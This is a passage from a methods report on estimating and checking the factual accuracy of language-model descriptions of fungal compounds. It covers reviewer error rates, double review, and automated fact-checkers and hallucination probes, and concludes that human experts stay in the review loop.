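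Once a laboratory knows its reviewers' error rates, it can correct the pass rate. Let *a* be the share of good outputs that the whole review rejects and *b* the share of bad outputs that it accepts. If the true share of good outputs is *g*, the observed pass rate is *g*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *g*)*b*. Solving for *g* gives:

*g* = (observed pass rate − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

In Task 2, 44% of GPT-4's outputs passed the whole review. If the reviewers rejected 19% of good outputs and accepted 5% of bad ones, the true share of good outputs would be about 51%. If they rejected 5% of good outputs and accepted 20% of bad ones, it would be about 31%. Reviewer error can therefore shift a model's pass rate by as much as many of the differences between models.

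A second independent review catches errors that one person overlooks. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. In practice, they will miss some of the same errors, and a second reviewer who knows the first one's verdict may defer to it. Huang and colleagues saw this in their pilot, where second annotators with a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first. Both reviewers should therefore record a verdict before they talk, and the study should report how often they disagreed at each check.

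Two reviewers also need a rule for combining their verdicts. Rejecting whatever either reviewer rejects would catch more errors, but it would raise false rejections at each check from 5% to almost 10%. Niwa and colleagues prioritized verdicts backed by a passage over "not enough information", and let the majority decide when supporting and refuting verdicts conflicted. These rules settled 98% of the factuality labels among three annotators, and two more people discussed the rest. Two reviewers who disagree have no majority, so they have to compare their evidence.

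Reviewing everything twice may be impractical. In the compound study, a second expert could have concentrated on the 221 outputs that passed every check in the two tasks, since those are the ones a laboratory would use. Partial checking can also be effective when there are several rounds. Huang and colleagues replayed their audits as if the specialists had checked only a random share of the disagreements in each round. Accuracy after the last round was 89.5% with three-quarters of the disagreements checked, almost as high as with all of them checked, but 76.2% with only a quarter checked.

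Eleven prompts about each of ten compounds are useful for studying how wording affects an answer, but one prompt about each of 110 compounds would give a far more precise estimate of a model's factual accuracy. It would also take more work, because the expert would have to compile 110 lists of producers instead of ten. With any design, a laboratory should publish an interval with every pass rate and calculate it using compounds rather than answers as the unit of analysis.

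## Using software for some of the checks

The hours and costs estimated so far are for people doing all the checking. Programs can now do part of every check, often for a few cents. They are much better at simple parts, such as looking up a name, than at deciding whether the literature supports a claim. The programs that do best at this harder task read whole documents.

### Form and relevance

Newer models' outputs rarely fail the first screen, so a person who reads all of them may spend more time than the expert saves. Using a program for this screen avoids the problem, and it costs almost nothing to run.

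The crudest screening program is a readability formula. The Flesch Reading Ease score, on which higher numbers mean easier text, is:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) used this score on summaries of cancer research. Lay summaries by language models had a median of 42.3, compared with 28.8 for a different set written by people. But the formula measures only the length of words and sentences. "Aspergillus fumigatus produces festuclavine" has 15 syllables in four words and scores about −114, although a chemist would find it clear. A nonsensical sentence made of short words would score much higher.

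A language model can also judge relevance. Stenzl and colleagues had models and experts rank three versions of each summary, two of which left out important information or added irrelevant details. Agreement beyond chance was 0.11 among the experts, 0.36 among the models and 0.16 between the two groups. When experts disagree this much, their rankings cannot show whether the models ranked well. The first screen is easier because the reviewer only has to decide whether a text is about the compound.

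### Names and identifiers

Sokolova, Kosenkov and colleagues (2025) built Alvessa, a software research assistant for questions about genes and drug targets (*An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment*). It retrieves database records, writes an answer from them and then checks every statement in two ways. Fixed rules test whether the statement cites a record that exists and whether every identifier in the statement appears in the cited evidence. A language model separately judges whether the evidence supports the statement. A statement must pass both checks. If 30% or more of the statements are unsupported, the whole answer fails and the system rewrites it.

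To test the checker, Sokolova and colleagues had another language model insert plausible errors into the answers. They also tested a version of the checker that could not see the retrieved records:

| Inserted error | Caught with the records | Caught without them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifier | 100% | 61.3% |
| Wrong number | 92.1% | 13.2% |

With the records, the checker also caught every direct contradiction and 92.3% of overstatements. These rates don't show how many correct statements it rejected. Still, the fall to 13.2% is a good reason not to ask a model to check dates from memory. A model working from memory would probably miss an error like the wrong year in ChatGPT's definition of myriocin.

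The same rules would work for fungi, since a program could reject any name without an exact match in MycoBank. As with the ontology matching by Hamed and colleagues, a match would not show that the fungus makes the compound.

General web search seems to be a poor substitute for a specialist database. Alvessa, which uses specialist databases, correctly answered 96.4% of 720 multiple-choice questions about genes and proteins. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 53.7% correctly on its own and 52.4% with web search. Sokolova and colleagues wrote these questions around the kinds of database that Alvessa uses, which favours their system. But Alvessa also did better on an independent set, answering 70.4% correctly against 34.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own.

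### Flagging invented names during writing

Obeso and colleagues tried to detect invented entities without looking anything up. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers that a language model computes internally as it writes. For each token *i*, the probe takes the vector of numbers *h_i* from a late layer of the network and calculates:

*p_i* = σ(*w* · *h_i* + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ turns the result into a probability. An entity's score is the highest *p_i* among its tokens, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag the whole entity.

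The best version of the probe, which also adds a small set of trainable weights to the language model, caught about 70% of the unsupported entities in long answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 entities were unsupported, the probe would flag about 70 of them along with 90 supported ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. The rates are approximate because a language model with web search supplied the labels. When Obeso and colleagues tested this labelling model by planting 904 errors, it found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

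A probe needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies usually keep private. A laboratory could instead run the finished text through an open model that has a probe. In tests on five open models, probes worked nearly as well on text from another model as on text from their own model.

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't designed to catch false relations between real entities, because there is no invented name to find. Most of the wrong fungi named in the compound study were errors of this kind, so a probe would be more useful for warning readers about made-up names than for replacing the entity check.

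### Testing a relation against the literature

To judge whether a fungus makes a compound, a program has to search for papers and weigh them. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 718 single-sentence claims from expert-maintained databases. One false claim is that the protein CSK directly activates the protein SRC, which it actually inhibits. Checking this claim is close to the task in STEP 2A, because both names are real and only the relation is wrong.

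The programs could answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain". The table gives the share of all claims on which the verdict matched the database, so "uncertain" counts as a mismatch. Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose agents that were given tools for searching papers in this test. ProClaim is the team's own system. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Subject of the claims | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | Claude Code | Codex | ProClaim |
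|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions between proteins | 63% | 83% | 86% | 80% |
| Signals between cells | 53% | 74% | 74% | 78% |
| Gene regulation | 21% | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Planets around other stars | 7% | 55% | 57% | 66% |
| States of atomic nuclei | 5% | 22% | 19% | 52% |

The last three rows leave out claims that a model could answer correctly from memory, which partly explains the very low scores without search. These rows are therefore a better guide to performance on obscure compounds than questions about famous proteins would be.

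Claude Code's 22% share of matching verdicts on atomic nuclei understates its usefulness, because it answered "uncertain" for 65% of those claims and was wrong about only 13%. A program that passes hard cases to an expert is much more useful than one that guesses, but the share of matching verdicts doesn't distinguish between them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected claims when it read too little. For the claims about proteins and cell signals, it matched the database 60.3% of the time when given one abstract chosen by experts, and 52.2% when given five found by a search. It often treated missing support as a refutation, a mistake human reviewers also make.

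Taking structured notes can also make a program's verdicts more accurate. ProClaim extracts relevant facts from each paper and records whether they support or oppose the claim. On a sample of 200 claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right verdict 77% of the time from these notes, 70% from the full texts where available and 65% from the abstracts. An expert could also check such notes faster than the papers.

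### Snippet checkers and document readers

Older programs for checking descriptions split a text into claims, search the web for each one and compare it with the short extracts in the search results. This works for simple facts, such as a country's capital, because one sentence is often enough to check them. But the evidence for a scientific claim may be spread over a paper's methods, tables and discussion.

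Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval to read more. It takes context from the whole report containing the claim, plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then queries each document for details that the summary left out, such as the species or dose. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again until it reaches a verdict or uses up its budget.

They compared it with other programs on DeepFact-Bench, their set of claims from AI-written research reports. The first four programs in the table are snippet checkers, and GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that the researchers adapted. All the programs listed used GPT-4.1.

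| Program | Accuracy | Share of supported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims together | 77.9% | 88.2% | $0.30 |
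| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

About 59% of the test claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have done at least as well as any of the snippet checkers. The snippet checkers rejected many true claims because they found no matching extract. GPT-Researcher instead accepted nearly every claim, often just because a source was on the same topic.

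With GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%. Its published error rates imply that either version caught roughly four in five unsupported claims.

The comparison may overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because specialists settled the final labels after seeing its verdicts and reasons. On two older test sets with independent labels, it scored 84.6% and 82.0%. Huang and colleagues then examined the disagreements, attributed many of them to faulty labels and raised the estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%. Checking only disagreements can't lower an accuracy estimate, because it misses claims that the program and the label both get wrong. The true figures probably lie between the original and revised estimates.

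For a short description, software saves less than the price per claim suggests. Checking five claims separately would cost $5.80, while an expert who took 20 minutes at $30 an hour would cost $10. Checking the five together would cost $1.50. Checking claims together suits descriptions of compounds because all the claims concern the same compound and often depend on the same papers.

Niwa and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, on their Japanese claims. They used a scale where 1 is perfect and every verdict has equal weight. From memory, GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.60. The scores rose to 0.77 and 0.75 when the models were given the passage that settled the claim, and to 0.70 and 0.71 when they had to find it among extracts from up to ten pages.

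Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 77% of supplementary claims but only 67% of those that directly answered the question. For GPT-5.1 the gap was four percentage points, which could be due to chance. In Task 2, the claim about the fungus is the one that answers the question, so a high average over a whole description could hide errors in the claim that matters most.

Four small open models also tended to accept a claim when they were given the answer it came from. One marked 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim and its evidence, but 93% when also given the question and the answer. A laboratory that uses a small model should give it each claim and its evidence without the question or answer.

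If a text cites papers, a cheap program may be enough to check the citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that a small model separated supported from unsupported claims about as well as GPT-4o. But on the same set of texts, the strictest of five checkers classed three to six times as many citations as unsupported as the most lenient did. A laboratory therefore has to set the cut-off for calling a citation unsupported using examples that experts have already judged, and can then choose the cheapest checker.

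### Finding the wrong words

An expert would save time if a program could mark the exact error in a paragraph. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,001 answers from a strictly moderated science forum. A language model reversed a statement or swapped a term, for example "DNA" for "RNA", and people confirmed that each result was plausible but false.

A model had to mark a stretch of text whose overlap with the real error was at least 0.5. The overlap is the number of characters the two stretches share divided by the number they cover together. If the error was the full name "Aspergillus terreus", marking only "terreus" would score 7/19, or 0.37, and count as a miss.

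GPT-4o correctly judged whether an answer contained an error 67% of the time. It located 47% of the swapped terms, and even when the error was marked, it supplied the right replacement for only 28%. Strict scoring explains only a little of the failure to locate errors, because about 90% of the wrong markings across all the models did not overlap the real error. Models often marked a prominent technical term that was correct.

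Newer results are better in some respects. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 0.64 out of 1 for finding the sentence with an error but only 0.43 for finding the exact words. The tasks include summarisation and translation, so the scores can't be compared directly with those for science answers.

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) reports a different problem. On one set of clinical notes, 15 models identified the sentence with the error 69% of the time on average, but most of them also tended to report errors in correct notes. A program like this can show the expert where to look first, but an error it reports is a weak reason to reject a text.

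### Software flags, experts review

CIViC is an open database of what genetic variants mean for cancer patients. Anyone can contribute, but a small team of editors has to review the entries and can't keep up. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, built a program to show the editors which entries to read first.

The program retrieves the five most relevant passages from the paper that an entry cites. A small open model, which the team trained on expert-labelled examples, then judges three times whether the passages support the entry. The program flags the entry if even one verdict is unexpected. The model was 89% accurate with passages chosen by people and 85% accurate with passages the program retrieved. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which had no such training, were 74% and 72% accurate with the passages chosen by people.

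Editors then reviewed 90 randomly chosen entries. Of the 14 that the program had flagged, 4 (28.6%) contained errors, compared with 3 of the 76 others (3.9%). Reading only the flagged entries, 15.6% of the sample, would have found 57% of the entries with errors. The result is promising, but it is based on only seven entries with errors, and the 95% interval for the share caught runs from about 25% to 84%.

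A more informative review covered all the flagged entries, of which an expert could check 245. Of those, 91 (37%) had already been rejected, had revisions pending or needed changes. The expert classified the problems in 66 of the 91, and the most common, found in 29, was the wrong level of detail, such as "breast cancer" instead of a more specific type. A program can evidently help check specificity as well as factuality.

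The models' explanations were less dependable. Experts found 84% of GPT-4.1's explanations helpful, but 14% contained major errors. In one, GPT-4.1 wrongly wrote that the cited paper had tested ibuprofen. Editors should therefore use an explanation to find the relevant passage and then read it.

A second program can narrow the search further. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted, without seeing the checker's verdicts, and found five wrong. The error rate was 27.3% among claims that a second model disputed and 2.2% among randomly chosen ones. These rates must represent about 3 of 11 and 2 of 89 claims, so the size of the difference is uncertain. All five errors were small, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

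Huang and colleagues also had programs audit each other's verdicts on the seeded claims. In every pairing, the verdicts were more accurate after the audit. But a stronger auditor made little difference, because it could only choose between the evidence the two programs had already found.

Stenzl and colleagues used a panel of five models to check facts in cancer summaries against the original abstracts. The models agreed most closely with the combined verdict of a panel of experts, at a kappa of 0.67, when at least four models had to accept a fact. Individual experts agreed with one another at only 0.43. Combining opinions removes some individual mistakes in both panels, so the higher figure doesn't mean the models are better judges than the experts. The team chose the four-of-five rule because it gave the best agreement, so it may do less well on new summaries.

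People still need to review the work of even the newest models. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), GPT-6 Astra searched the web for evidence on 198 claims made by AI research systems, all of which an earlier audit had left unresolved. It found support for 135, classed 35 as having drifted from their evidence and left 28 open. People then reviewed 20 selected labels and changed six (30%). Those 20 were probably harder than average, so 30% is not a general error rate.

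### How much to leave to software

The argument for relying on software is strongest where experts have little time and the evidence is scattered. In *DeepFact*, a program built on GPT-4.1 judged more of the seeded claims correctly than specialists working alone. That program was the weakest of the three that the specialists later audited, and much stronger models have come out since. A laboratory that rejects software because it makes mistakes should first test its own reviewers on the same claims.

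Programs have also matched experts at reading single papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models with a panel of experts on 24 papers about whether a virus similar to one found in mice causes breast cancer in humans. Three experts answered the specialist questions on each paper. The researchers then added a model's answers to see whether agreement in the group fell. Agreement fell with the two Gemini models, partly because one of them rated the evidence too generously, but not with GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

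This test measures how much a model resembles an expert, which is not quite the same as being right. With 24 papers, the test could also miss a small difference. The models were weakest at spotting contradictions within a paper and at judging its methods, and they mentioned possible errors less often than the experts did.

The models also agreed with one another more than the experts did. If models tend to make the same mistakes, a second model will miss some of the first one's errors. GPT-4, ChatGPT and BioGPT-large all confused conidiogenone with spore formation, and a checker that did the same could have found plenty of papers to support their descriptions. Giving the checker the compound's database record would reduce this risk.

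Using several different systems catches more errors than using one, but some errors escape all of them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which he had created by deleting passages. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also add up across systems. An expert's list of required facts is probably a better safeguard against omissions than another model.

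Unfamiliar entities are another reason to keep an expert. The programs that did well on proteins did much worse on atomic nuclei, and they may also do poorly on a little-studied fungal compound. A further reason is accountability. When a database entry could influence a patient's treatment or months of laboratory work, someone has to answer for it and be able to show which paper supports it. A person can't do that if they approve a program's result without opening the paper.

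For the compound protocol, software could sensibly screen the text, look up each name and collect passages for every pair of compound and fungus. The expert would then check each pair once and spend most of the remaining time on claims that the software rejected, could not settle or judged inconsistently. The expert should also check a random sample of the accepted claims, since 3 of the 7 errors in CIViC's random sample were in entries that the program had not flagged.
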